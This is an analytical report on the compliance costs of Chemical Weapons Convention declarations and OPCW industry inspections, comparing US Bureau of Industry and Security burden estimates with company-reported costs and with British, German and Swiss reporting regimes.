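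These readings of the treaty reduce the number of declarations, but a company still has to check whether it must file one. The Schedule 2 rules cover the three previous years, so the site in the first example needs 27 figures, one for each of three activities at three plants in each year. It also needs nine forecasts for the coming year, because planned activity above the threshold must be declared too. The site therefore needs 36 figures for one chemical to establish that it has nothing to declare. If Plant A had made 101 kilograms in one year, the site would have had to file a record for that year and the two after it.

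The result also depends on what counts as a plant. If A and B were a single plant, it would have produced 120 kilograms and the site would have to declare. BIS published separate guidance on where one plant ends and another begins, because the definitions in its rules contained undefined terms.

The 3,698 hours do not include any of this checking, because BIS counts only the filings it receives. It also leaves out declarations from companies that did not need to file, which officials return, even though those companies did all the work of preparing them.

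The number of firms that check the rules and find they have nothing to declare is unknown, but it seems that checking can be difficult. BXA conservatively estimated that the rules cover 25,000 chemicals or more, so it could not publish a complete list. It said that its schedules contained enough information for "a qualified chemist" to decide whether a chemical is covered. A company that is still unsure can ask BIS for a ruling, and should include the chemical's structural formula and registry number if it can. BIS issued 338 such rulings between 2000 and February 2006, or about one a week.

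The official total leaves out the hours companies spend finding out that they are exempt, which could easily exceed the hours it counts. BIS receives about 1,400 fewer UDOC filings a year than BXA expected in 1999. If that many companies had each spent three hours checking, they would have used 4,200 hours, more than the current yearly total for all declarations. Most of them would have had to check thoroughly only once, but a company near a threshold has to check every year.

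### The cost of keeping records

One respondent asked BXA to require companies to keep supporting documents for only three years instead of five. BXA kept the five-year rule because it matches the period in which the government can take enforcement action.

For two decades officials estimated the cost of storage from Washington office rents. They assumed that each company, or in later years each filing, needed a filing cabinet taking up 1.5 square feet, and multiplied this by the average rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* with figures for 2009 multiplied 1.5 square feet × $35 × 795 filings and requests to get about $41,700. By 2019 the estimate had risen to $71,808 because officials now put Washington rents at $68 a square foot, although the number of filings and requests had fallen to 704.

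This is weak evidence about chemical plants, many of which are far from Washington. BIS also noted for years that most companies used electronic records before it dropped the storage cost.

Finding the records may be a bigger burden than storing them. BIS reported in 2006 that many plants no longer kept everything on paper or on site, and that inspectors often asked for paper documents to check the electronic ones. Records from an earlier inspection were especially useful when the staff had changed. BIS's figures for declarations don't separately count the time spent organising records so that someone else can find them years later.

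### The same hours since 1999

The Department of Commerce renewed the paperwork estimate in 2013, and BIS's *Supporting Statement* of 2016 gives the next set of figures. The second column of the table shows the number of companies for 1999 and the number of filings and compliance requests for later years.

| Estimate | Companies or filings | Declaration hours | Inspections | Inspection hours | Total hours |
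|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 (forecast) | 2,201 | 11,656 | 40 | 23,053 | 34,709 |
| 2009 figures | 795 | 3,930 | 21 | 12,117 | 16,047 |
| 2013 (2012 figures) | 760 | 3,850 | 19 | 10,963 | 14,813 |
| 2016 (2015 figures) | 792 | 4,036 | 14 | 8,078 | 12,114 |
| 2019 (2018 figures) | 704 | 3,700 | 21 | 12,117 | 15,817 |
| 2025 (year not given) | 704 | 3,698 | 21 | 12,117 | 15,815 |

The total fell by more than half after 1999 because far fewer companies filed than BXA had forecast and the OPCW carried out fewer inspections. The hours for each kind of filing stayed the same, so the drop does not show that declarations became easier. Between 2016 and 2019 the total rose by 3,703 hours, because seven more inspections added 4,039 hours and 88 fewer filings subtracted 336. The two-hour difference between 2019 and 2025 is due to rounding.

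The published totals are not always current. In April 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review* (2019) listed 14,813 hours a year and 779 respondents for the rules. These were the 2012 figures, and the 779 again included inspections. The supporting statement for the same renewal gave a total of 15,817 hours.

The 1999 forecast probably understated the work of a first filing. BXA assumed one declaration per company, but the first package, due in March 2000, covered several years. A UDOC producer that was above the threshold every year from 1996 to 1999 had to report on all four years. Schedule 2 sites had to go back to 1994, and four respondents warned that the records might no longer exist or that a former owner might have them. BXA agreed not to treat missing records from before the rules as a violation.

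The companies in the field test were using unfamiliar forms, so 5.3 hours may be too high an estimate for a company that has filed every year since. A small company filing for the first time, without staff who deal with regulators, could need far longer. BIS could settle this by asking a few dozen companies to time their next declaration, but it still relies on the field test.

Companies have not pressed it to do so. BIS or its parent department invited public comments before the renewals with figures for 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018, and again in 2025, but received none. Companies may have thought the estimates were about right, or may have decided that a form they expected to finish in a day was not worth commenting on.

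## What does an inspection cost the plant?

American companies report spending about $12,000 on average to host an OPCW inspection, roughly 40 times what BIS estimates for an ordinary declaration. BIS's official count of staff hours implies a cost of about $32,600. That count comes from two mock inspections held before the US rules took effect, and the companies' reports suggest it is far too high.

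### Notice and preparation

An inspection begins with a message from the OPCW to the State Department. The class of chemical determines how much warning the plant gets and how long the inspectors may stay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the part of the US rules that covers these visits, has the following limits:

| Class | Minimum notice to the US government | Longest inspection | Most visits per site in a year |
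|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country (72 for a first inspection) | Set by an agreement for each site | Set by the OPCW according to risk |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 |
| UDOCs | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 |

The limits on inspection length don't count the opening briefing or the closing meeting, so BIS expects a visit to a UDOC plant to take about two days and a visit to a Schedule 2 site to take four or five. The Schedule 1 limits currently affect no American company, because none has a declared Schedule 1 production facility.

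The State Department has six hours to pass the notice on. A Schedule 2 site, which has more to prepare, may therefore have only 42 hours to get ready, while a UDOC plant has at least 114.

BIS also contacts the plant to ask whether it consents to the inspection and whether it wants help. If the company does not consent within four hours, BIS seeks an administrative warrant. Wilfully refusing an authorised inspection is unlawful under the U.S. Code.

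BIS will send an advance team free of charge to a company that wants help. The team usually arrives one or two days after the OPCW gives notice, so it may reach a Schedule 2 site only shortly before the inspectors do. Companies can also ask for a visit long before any inspection. By February 2006 BIS had made 81 of these assistance visits, more than the 67 inspections it had hosted.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, staff should prepare the records and the briefing, identify confidential information, and check the declaration against the plant's data. If they find a mistake in the declaration, they can correct it at the briefing.

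### What happens on site

The briefing may last up to three hours. Company staff describe the site's layout, boundaries, safety rules and manufacturing, and show a simplified diagram of the process. They must also list every scheduled chemical on the site, including any in amounts too small to declare.

A tour of the whole site usually follows. The rules don't require one, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recommends it because it helps inspectors find their way around. Staff have to account for anything that might suggest secret production of a Schedule 1 chemical. The BIS paper *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists such signs as armed guards, guard dogs, decontamination equipment, emergency shelters and blast protection. Many of these are routine or compulsory at American chemical plants, so staff may spend part of the tour explaining ordinary safety equipment.

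The inspectors then look at the declared plants more closely. They may follow the process from the delivery of raw materials to the handling of waste, take photographs and interview employees. A US government "host team" escorts them throughout, and its leader decides whether a request to see something is reasonable. The company still needs people on hand who know each area well enough to answer questions.

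Checking records takes much more work at a Schedule 2 site than at other plants. Inspectors there ask for a "material balance" covering the previous three years and the current year to date. For a chemical that the plant produces, the calculation is:

Opening stock + amount produced = amount transferred + closing stock

Suppose a plant began the year with 3 tonnes of a chemical, made 40, transferred 38 and had 4 left at the end. It has to account for 43 tonnes, but the transfers and remaining stock add up to only 42. Staff must explain the missing tonne, perhaps as waste or as residue left in drums. They also have to organise the records so that inspectors can trace a yearly total back to individual batches, and inspectors usually ask to see some of the batch sheets.

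Schedule 3 and UDOC sites do not need a material balance. Inspectors spot-check documents such as production logs, maintenance records and utility reports to see whether output was within the declared range. For example, a UDOC plant that declared 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes does not have to account for every tonne.

Plants already keep most of the records that inspectors need. For its *Amendment to Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Regulations and Handbook and Forms*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked nine Schedule 2 sites how long it would take to prepare and keep records showing where their chemicals went. All five that replied said they already kept such records, either for their declarations or for their own purposes. BIS concluded that requiring the records added no burden. That may be true of keeping them, but staff still have to find and arrange the records and explain them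 to inspectors at short notice.

Inspectors may also take samples, but by February 2006 they had done so in only two industry inspections worldwide, neither in the United States. They may test the samples only for undeclared scheduled chemicals unless the two sides agree otherwise. BIS's cost figures for 2012, 2015 and 2018, and those in its 2025 statement, each include one Schedule 2 inspection with sampling, but BIS does not give the cost of these inspections separately.

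Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go over their written preliminary findings with the host team and company staff. They do not give a pass or fail grade. The OPCW issues its final report about two weeks after the inspectors return, and the company gets at least seven working days to comment on it. BIS writes to the company about anything it must still do, such as amend its declaration. The last task is the cost report, due within 90 days of the inspection.

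BIS has not published how much staff time each of these stages takes. The order of events suggests that preparation takes a large share, particularly at a UDOC plant, where staff have at least 114 hours' warning and inspectors stay for two days.

### The first seven companies

GAO collected the first measured costs from the first seven companies to host inspections, which began in May 2000. Brock presented them to a House subcommittee that September in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (2000). The subcommittee wanted to know what a similar system for biological weapons might cost drug companies.

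The seven companies reported costs from $6,000 to $107,000, or about $11,000 to $195,000 in 2024 prices. GAO could not audit the figures. It did not publish each company's total or an average, so readers cannot tell whether most companies were near the bottom or the top of the range.

Part of the difference came from what companies chose to count. One included everything it spent on complying with the treaty rules, including preparing its first declaration, and the cost of briefing executives at headquarters about the inspection. Another included a practice inspection it held before receiving notice of the real one. Others counted only costs from the notice until the inspectors left. Two reported just labour and travel, while others added conference rooms, photocopying, faxes and deliveries.

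The companies also valued labour differently. Some used the actual wages of the people involved, and others used a standard hourly rate. Most added employee benefits, but one did not. Two companies set up a separate accounting code to track the costs, while another decided this would waste money because inspections were so infrequent.

Some companies did spend more than others. One stopped production during the inspection for safety reasons and included an estimate of the lost business in its costs. Two hired outside lawyers, while the rest used their own. One trained employees who might meet the inspectors. A site with several covered chemicals would also have had more to prepare than a site with one.

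Brock blamed the inconsistent accounting partly on the Commerce Department, which had not told companies in detail which costs to include or how to calculate them. BIS now asks companies to include staff time, administrative and legal costs, any effect on production and other directly related costs, but they still have to report only the total.

The seven were also unusual because every site inspected by then made or used Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, which get the most demanding inspections. Brock expected visits to Schedule 3 and UDOC sites to cost less.

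### Has the cost fallen?

By February 2006 the average cost to a company was about $24,000, according to BIS's *5-Year Review of Industry Implementation*. This was 55% below the $54,172 that officials had forecast in 1999. BIS attributed the lower cost partly to good preparation and to its cooperation with companies.

BIS and the Commerce Department have published later averages in their paperwork renewals. The fourth column of the table below adjusts the company average for US consumer price inflation. It treats the 2006 figure as 2003 dollars because the inspections took place between 2000 and early 2006.

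| Period | Inspections | Average cost to company | In 2024 prices | Average cost to US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to early 2006 | 67 | about $24,000 | about $41,000 | not given |
| Fiscal year 2009 | 21 | $9,743 | $14,200 | $24,118 |
| Fiscal year 2012 | 19 | $8,514 | $11,600 | $20,625 |
| Fiscal year 2015 | 14 | $7,218 | $9,600 | $15,686 |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 21 | $7,017 | $8,800 | $18,343 |
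| 2025 statement (year not given) | 21 | $11,928 | $11,900 | $24,731 |

The average fell by half in cash terms between the 2006 and 2025 figures, and by about 70% after inflation. Most of the drop had happened by 2009, and the average has risen since 2018.

The early drop is hard to interpret because the kind of site that inspectors visited also changed. In 2000, almost all US inspections were first visits to Schedule 2 sites. By 2005, 70% were at Schedule 3 sites. The OPCW was also increasing its inspections of UDOC plants worldwide, and by 2009 it had a new method of choosing sites. The Department of Commerce reported that the new method had raised US inspections from 11 to 21 a year.

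Inspector-days give a rough idea of how much the mix of sites affects the average cost. In 2024, the OPCW used about eight for a UDOC inspection and 18 for a Schedule 2 inspection. If companies' costs varied in the same proportion, replacing every Schedule 2 inspection with a UDOC inspection would cut the average by 56%. Between the 2006 and 2009 figures, the average fell by about 65% after inflation, although the mix of sites changed only partly. On this assumption, some of the saving had another cause. But companies' costs may differ more between the two kinds of site than inspector-days do, since only Schedule 2 sites need a material balance.

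In early inspections, officials and inspectors also generally drafted an agreement during the first visit to a Schedule 2 site, using information from the company, on how future inspections there would work. OPCW members later decided that these agreements were not always necessary, and drafting them became rare. Only two US facilities have ever had one approved.

Experience with inspections probably helped BIS more than it helped companies, because BIS officials attend every inspection, while a typical plant may host one only every few decades. Companies could still benefit from that experience through BIS's guides and advance teams.

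The later averages come from small numbers of visits, so a few expensive ones could change them a lot. The 14 companies that hosted inspections in fiscal 2015 spent a total of $101,055, according to the Department of Commerce. That total is less than the cost of the most expensive inspection in GAO's group of seven. If one of the 14 had spent $50,000, the other 13 would have averaged about $3,900.

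The rise since 2018 could have a similar explanation. The average rose 70% before adjusting for inflation, which adds up to about $103,000 across 21 inspections. One visit as expensive as GAO's $107,000 case would account for nearly all of that. The mix of sites may also have contributed, since inspectors visited no Schedule 3 sites in fiscal 2018 but did visit some in the year used for the 2025 figure. BIS doesn't explain the increase.

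It is also unclear whether $11,928 is the average of 21 actual inspections. The 2025 total of $250,488 is exactly 21 times that figure, and the government's total is also an exact multiple of 21, whereas the totals in earlier years did not divide evenly. BIS may have taken averages from a recent year and multiplied them by the 21 inspections it reported for 2018.

The government has better data. Section 309 of the 1998 act that applied the treaty to American companies requires the president to report to Congress on inspections every year, in classified and unclassified versions. BIS takes its averages from these reports. The U.S. Code requires the reports to give the government's cost for each inspection, but only the total cost to companies. That total doesn't show how much more a Schedule 2 site spends than a UDOC plant. BIS could work this out from the cost reports that companies send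 it, but its published figures don't separate the two kinds of site.

### The official 577 hours

BIS estimates 577 hours per inspection, which equals one person working full time for more than 14 weeks. Inspections make up about three-quarters of BIS's total of 15,815 hours.

BIS's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* gives two accounts of where the figure comes from. The main text describes it as an average of "the actual total burden hours reported by industry". A footnote traces it to mock inspections at one Schedule 1 and one Schedule 2 facility before the rules took effect.

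The footnote is almost certainly right. In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration calculated 576.33 hours from those two mock inspections, including the time needed to prepare a cost report. BIS has used 577 hours in every renewal with figures for 2009 and later. An average of real reports would have changed from year to year, as the dollar averages did. The rules also require companies to report their costs, not their hours.

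The hours and the dollars do not fit together. At the $56.52 an hour that BIS uses, 577 hours would cost $32,612, but companies reported an average of $11,928. That would pay for only 211 hours. The same problem appears in each of the earlier years:

| Period | BIS's hourly rate | Cost of 577 hours | Hours that the reported cost would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2009 | $38.53 | $22,232 | 253 |
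| Fiscal year 2012 | $42.66 | $24,615 | 200 |
| Fiscal year 2015 | $43.52 | $25,111 | 166 |
| Fiscal year 2018 | $47.52 | $27,419 | 148 |
| 2025 statement | $56.52 | $32,612 | 211 |

In 2019 the Department of Commerce put the two numbers in the same table, with 577 hours directly above a "labor cost" of about $7,017. Dividing the cost by the hours gives a wage of $12.16 an hour, about a quarter of the rate used elsewhere in the same document.

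The 577 hours are also hard to reconcile with the timetable at a UDOC plant. The OPCW has to give only five days' notice, and the visit lasts about two days. With the minimum notice, ten people would have to work on nothing else for all seven days to use 577 hours, while four could cover 211 hours. A large site with many secrets might need ten people, but an ordinary plant that only has to pass spot checks probably does not. Neither mock inspection was at such a plant, and inspectors may stay up to four times as long at a Schedule 2 site.

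The 211 hours is also an estimate, and it could be too high. It assumes that companies spent the whole $11,928 on staff time, but some of the money may have gone on lawyers, travel or lost production. Engineers and managers may also cost more than $56.52 an hour with benefits and overheads included. At $100 an hour, $11,928 would pay for about 119 hours. The estimate could also be too low, because companies may leave some costs out of their reports. They bear the costs whatever they report, so they have little reason to track every hour.

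Replacing 577 hours with 211 would cut the official total almost in half:

| | BIS's total | With 211 hours per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and related work | 3,698 hours | 3,698 hours |
| 21 inspections | 12,117 hours | about 4,430 hours |
| Total | 15,815 hours | about 8,130 hours |
| Cost at $56.52 an hour | $893,863 | about $459,000 |

Declarations would then account for about 45% of the hours instead of 23%. The estimate of declaration hours would still come from the nine-company field test, so only part of the new total would be based on what companies have reported since the rules took effect.

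Inspections cost the average site little per year because they are rare. In 2006, more than 640 US sites submitted declarations, and 97% of them were subject to inspection. At 21 inspections a year, each of those sites would have one about every 30 years on average. An $11,928 inspection spread over 30 years comes to about $400 a year, roughly $100 more than BIS estimates for a UDOC declaration. Schedule 2 sites pay more because inspectors visit them more often and stay longer.

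### Who pays for what

The company pays for its own staff, any outside lawyers and any lost production. The US government pays for the host team, including salaries, travel and equipment, and for testing the equipment that the inspectors bring. It also pays for an FBI representative, who must be present under the 1998 act. The government's costs come to $24,731 per inspection in the 2025 statement, about twice what the company spends.

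Host teams used to be larger. Between 2000 and 2005 they typically had six to eight people from the Commerce Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, plus the FBI representative. BIS planned to take over the Defense agency's role by the end of 2006 and remove one or two people from each team. The Commerce Department reported in its renewal with figures for 2012 that smaller teams had reduced the overall cost of inspections. The government's average inspection cost has since risen again in cash terms, but after inflation it is about 30% lower than in 2009. It is also far below the $110,240 that officials forecast in 1999.

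The OPCW pays the inspectors' salaries, travel and accommodation from its members' contributions. The United States was due to provide a quarter of the organisation's funds for 2001, so American taxpayers paid part of this cost.

Help from the Defense Department is the main exception to free government assistance. A company may ask the department to help it prepare for an inspection, but it normally has to repay the cost. The US national authority pays instead if the company is a small business, or if the company makes Schedule 3 chemicals or UDOCs above the declaration thresholds and is not involved with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals.

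## What have European companies had to do, and what has it cost them?

Few figures exist for what the treaty costs European companies. A British minister gave Parliament an official total in 1995, "as high as £8 million", but did not say how officials had calculated it or what period it covered. Applying American costs to Britain's current declarations and inspections gives a much lower figure, about £100,000 a year for all organisations together. But British rules cover more than American ones, because firms must report even tiny amounts of some chemicals.

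### Who reports in Britain

Britain's national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. These include universities and government laboratories as well as companies. The often-quoted figure of about 400 is older and appears in *The Chemical Weapons Convention UK National Authority*, a leaflet from the former energy department, DECC, and in the *Annual Report for 2017 on the operation of The Chemical Weapons Act* (2018) from its successor, BEIS.

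Most of them never file a full declaration. The last column of the table shows how many organisations stayed below the treaty's thresholds and reported only so that the authority could add their amounts to national totals.

| Year | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | UDOCs | National totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 153 | not collected |
| 2004 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 142 | 281 |
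| 2017 | 1 | 13 | 6 | 85 | 284 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 66 | 253 |

The 2025 figures add up to 329, counting an organisation twice if it reported in two categories. Reports for national totals make up 77% of them. Full declarations fell from 178 in 1998 to 76 in 2025, so the treaty probably takes less of British industry's time than it once did, even if no single form has become easier.

Companies have to make their forecasts early. The authority sent the OPCW its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 forecasts for 2026 on 23 September 2025, more than five weeks before the treaty deadline. Manufacturers therefore had to estimate their 2026 output more than three months before the year began. The authority sent the records for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days early.

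### Licences and penalties

Britain also requires a licence to make, hold or use any Schedule 1 chemical, although the treaty's declaration threshold for producing them is 100 grams. Organisations that handle no more than five grams a year in total can register under a general licence, and those that handle more need an individual one. Fifteen organisations used the general licence in 2017, and the authority issued seven individual licences that year. In 2025 it issued individual licences to 11 organisations.

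When the House of Lords debated the bill in January 1996, Lord Peston, the opposition spokesman, objected that this went further than the treaty, which permits research with such chemicals. Lord Fraser, the minister, replied that the general licence would cut the burden on small users to "the bare minimum". Peston also pointed out that a newspaper had managed to buy two ingredients of mustard gas from chemical suppliers. Fraser still refused to require licences for every scheduled chemical because he thought that would be out of proportion to the threat (Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament).

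Under the bill, failing to report could bring up to two years in prison, which led the Labour MP Mike Gapes to call its information powers "draconian" during the Commons debate in November 1995. One clause let the government require companies to identify themselves. Phillip Oppenheim, the trade minister, said this was necessary because the industry was large and scattered and nobody had a single list of the firms involved. He added that other countries had found that few companies might respond without criminal sanctions (Hansard (1995)). Anyone who held the chemicals for a purpose the treaty does not permit could face life imprisonment.

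### About five industrial inspections a year

The DECC leaflet's average of eight OPCW inspections a year is still about right. Britain received 227 between 1997 and 2025, or 7.8 a year. But 78 of them were at Schedule 1 facilities, at a store of old chemical weapons or at former weapons plants. The other 149, about five a year, were at sites with Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals or UDOCs.

The number of industrial inspections in the UK varies from year to year. In 2025, inspectors visited three plants that make unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs) and no other industrial sites. They made nine industrial visits in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), but only one each in 2020 and 2022.

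From 2016 to 2025, inspectors made 51 visits to British Schedule 2 and UDOC sites. An average of 91 British organisations a year filed full declarations for Schedules 2 and 3 and UDOCs. At that rate, each could expect a visit about every 18 years, compared with about every 30 years for an American site. The true difference may be smaller, because some British organisations have several sites. The treaty's cap on inspections in any one country may also keep the American rate down.

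The procedure in Britain is much the same as in the United States, but the national authority may refund some of the company's expenses. The Department of Trade and Industry, which was then the authority, described the arrangements in *An Inspector Calls!* (2001), a guide for companies. A team usually has about four inspectors, who normally split into no more than two groups. Someone from the company and someone from the authority escort them whenever they leave their room, so the visit occupies at least two employees who know the plant well.

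According to the guide, the company should provide a lockable office with a telephone, a space with power and running water for any chemical analysis, a workroom for officials and, if possible, meals. The authority may refund these costs, and it arranges packed lunches if the site cannot provide food. The guide includes no offer to refund staff time, which is probably the largest expense.

In 2001, British officials also offered help through preliminary visits to every declared site that could expect an early inspection. An American company has to request such a visit.

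Some inspections now include sampling and analysis of chemicals, as happened at one British UDOC plant in 2024 and at another inspection in 2025. The site's own staff take the samples, which adds to the company's work, though the department gives no figures for how much.

### Germany and Switzerland

In Germany, the Foreign Office is the national authority, and the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) deals with industry. Companies file declarations with BAFA twice a year. Comparable counts of German declarants and inspections are hard to find.

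Germany, like Britain and the United States, needed a law to apply the treaty to companies. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (Bundesregierung, 1994), included criminal penalties for certain breaches.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023), a later bill to amend these rules, required companies to keep records for inspections. The government expected no extra cost to business that it could quantify, because the records would add work beforehand but save work during the inspection.

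The bill also put into law a procedure for resolving discrepancies in declared trade, such as when one country declares a larger shipment than the other. BAFA already did this in practice, so the government expected no significant new cost to officials. Both estimates measure the change from the previous rules, not the total German companies spend on declarations and inspections.

The treaty is one of many sources of paperwork for German chemical companies. According to the German Economic Institute, IW (2026), important sources of the industry's regulatory work include the European Union's rules on registering chemicals (REACH) and on classifying and labelling them (CLP).

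In Switzerland, the government's Spiez Laboratory collects the forms. Plants report what they produce, process and consume, while the company reports imports and exports. A firm whose head office handles trade may therefore need staff both there and at the plant to gather the data. Companies round quantities below ten tonnes to the nearest ten kilograms, according to the laboratory, whereas an American producer of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs) only ticks a box for the range its quantity falls in.

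Swiss companies must send in their figures within 45 days of the end of the year, by 14 February. US officials first proposed a deadline only one day earlier, but dropped it after companies objected.

### Reporting everything, or only what the treaty requires

In 1999 the US Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) wrote that other members of the convention had imposed "much broader reporting requirements" on their industries, but it did not name the countries. In those countries, companies sent in more information and the government decided what to forward to the OPCW. BXA asked companies only for what the OPCW required.

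The treaty requires governments to declare how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, but it does not define these national totals precisely. In the United States, BXA decided that it could add up the figures from sites above the thresholds and ignore the rest. Britain asks everyone who handles these chemicals to report, with no minimum amount. Many of the 253 organisations that reported for Britain's national totals in 2025 would probably not have had to report in the United States, though some may trade enough that American rules would also have required it.

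An older version of Austria's foreign trade law, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 15 AussHG Meldepflichten*, went further in another way by requiring companies to report acquiring or storing certain chemicals, as well as producing them. It set no minimum for chemicals on its List 2 and a minimum of ten tonnes a year for those on List 3. If these lists matched the treaty's schedules, a detergent factory that bought 15 tonnes of triethanolamine would have had to report it, although the treaty requires no plant-site declaration from such a factory.

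Broad rules mean more reports, but they can make it simpler for a company to decide whether to file. The American site with three plants needed 36 figures to establish that it had nothing to declare. A British site in the same position has to report wherever one plant ends and another begins, though it still needs to check whether it must file a full declaration. But a trader that imports a single drum of a Schedule 2 chemical has to file a report in Britain that American rules might not require.

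Some differences were smaller than BXA's remark suggests. BXA chose its 30% cut-off for Schedule 2 mixtures partly to match the rules of America's main trading partners.

Collecting more information also makes work for officials. Ministers told Parliament that Britain's trade department had spent £247,000 preparing for the treaty in 1994–95 and expected to spend up to £600,000 the following year (Hansard, 1995). MPs expected the new authority to have seven staff, which Lord Mayhew, a Liberal Democrat peer, thought "very few for the huge task".

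### The £8 million estimate

Oppenheim gave the £8 million figure to the Commons in November 1995. He said that officials had originally put industry's costs this high, but that his department had since simplified the forms, which would "significantly reduce the work load". He gave no revised total and did not separate the cost of declarations from the cost of inspections.

Robert Key, a Conservative MP, was alarmed at first by the cost given in the assessment, but the details reassured him because they involved "a small number of firms and small commitments by them". He still worried that the thresholds would exempt small firms. Oppenheim replied that the government saw no reason to apply the rules to smaller companies unnecessarily. Since 2004, however, firms below the thresholds have had to report for the national totals.

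The £8 million is hard to believe as a yearly figure. Britain received 154 declarations in 1997, so that would be about £52,000 per declaration. It was also about five times BXA's later forecast for all of American industry (at the exchange rate of the time, roughly $1.58 to the pound), even though BXA expected 14 times as many declarants. The British estimate may have covered several years, included the cost of setting up new systems, or been based on many more companies having to file.

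British companies said little publicly about the cost. The trade department issued over 2,500 copies of a consultation document in early 1995 and received 33 responses, 15 of them from trade organisations writing for their members. The minister said the responses were supportive overall (Hansard, 1995). Lord Peston told the Lords that no chemical firm had contacted him about the bill.

The responses did ask the government to minimise unavoidable burdens and to help companies with declarations and inspections, and they wanted strict protection for commercial secrets. But the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, warned in its briefing to Parliament that many companies' trade would suffer seriously if Britain was not among the first 65 countries to ratify. Chemicals had earned a trade surplus of about £4.5 billion in 1994.

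The American trade association made the same argument, but in Britain all the main parties supported the treaty, so nobody was collecting high cost estimates from companies to defeat it. The lack of public complaints is therefore only weak evidence that companies expected the work to be cheap.

### An illustration for Britain

American unit costs give a rough idea of what British organisations might spend now. The illustrative calculation below applies them to the 2025 counts of declarations and the ten-year average of five industrial inspections. It is not an estimate from British records.

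| Activity | Number a year | US cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 declarations | 18 | $673 | $12,114 |
| UDOC declarations | 66 | $300 | $19,800 |
| Reports for national totals | 253 | $141 | $35,673 |
| Inspections | 5 | $11,928 | $59,640 |
| **Total** | | | **$127,227** |

The total is about £98,000, assuming an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The table includes 18 Schedule 2 declarations, on the assumption that each of the nine organisations files one forecast and one record. It leaves out the single Schedule 1 declaration, which appears to come from the government laboratory at Porton Down.

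The weakest assumption is the time it takes to complete a report for national totals, because BIS has no estimate for such a form. The table uses BIS's figure of 2.5 hours for a Schedule 3 declaration. The overall total would fall to about £76,000 if a typical report took half an hour, and rise to about £180,000 if it took ten hours, perhaps because a distributor had to search through hundreds of sales.

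Inspections could also cost more. Using BIS's official figure of 577 hours instead of the average that American companies reported would raise the original total to about £177,000. Using both higher assumptions would raise it to about £260,000.

The calculation assumes that British staff cost the same as American ones and spend as long on each task. It also treats each organisation as one site, so the total is too low if some file for several. It leaves out Schedule 1 licences and the time firms spend finding out whether the rules apply to them. On the other hand, it does not subtract expenses that the British authority may refund.

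These omissions could easily add tens of thousands of pounds, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between the illustration and the 1995 estimate. Even if the £8 million was meant to cover ten years, that would be £800,000 a year, about three times the highest figure here before adjusting for inflation.

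## What did companies complain of, and what was changed?

Several of the American companies that doubted the treaty worried more about losing trade secrets than about the cost. Companies and their supporters also complained that the rules would burden small firms most, attract bad publicity and favour competitors in countries that declared less. Officials responded with legal protections for trade secrets and exempted many plants from having to declare. They later introduced simpler forms, but these saved very little time.

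### Trade secrets

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1997 that a maker of speciality chemicals had more to lose from an inspection than a bulk producer. A competitor can license the process for making a bulk chemical such as ethylene or find the operating conditions in published literature. Bulk producers compete on plant size, location and utilization, and on raw material costs, so an inspector would learn little that could help a rival.

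A speciality company makes much smaller amounts, often several products in turn on the same equipment. It has usually developed each process itself and does not license it to anyone. Johnson said an inspector watching one of Dixie's reactors would learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients, reaction time and purification method for that product, leaving the company with no secrets about how to make it.

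William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the same hearing that companies did not have to say in the UDOC declaration which chemicals a plant made. That answered only part of Johnson's objection, which was mainly about inspections. Reinsch also promised that officials would keep inspectors to the purpose of the visit and reject any inspectors they considered unsuitable. By September 2000 the United States had barred Cuban and Iranian nationals from inspecting its facilities.

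In that month Brock reported for GAO that the first seven companies to host inspections believed they had protected their secrets and still satisfied the inspectors. They did so mostly by simple means:

- One company moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom that inspectors would not enter.
- Another covered sections of pipe that showed which chemicals it was using.
- A third covered manuals describing its production processes.
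- One made sure that every screen in its control room showed nothing sensitive before it let inspectors in.
- Some wrote summaries of their production data because the raw records would have revealed too much.

The companies generally kept an escort with the inspectors throughout. OPCW staff must also sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. If an inspector seriously breaches confidentiality, the OPCW can waive their immunity, which allows them to be prosecuted or sued.

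GAO's finding is encouraging but limited, because the companies judged their own success within months of the visits, and a rival could use a stolen process without the owner finding out. However, these sites had Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, so they faced closer checks than a UDOC plant like Dixie's would.

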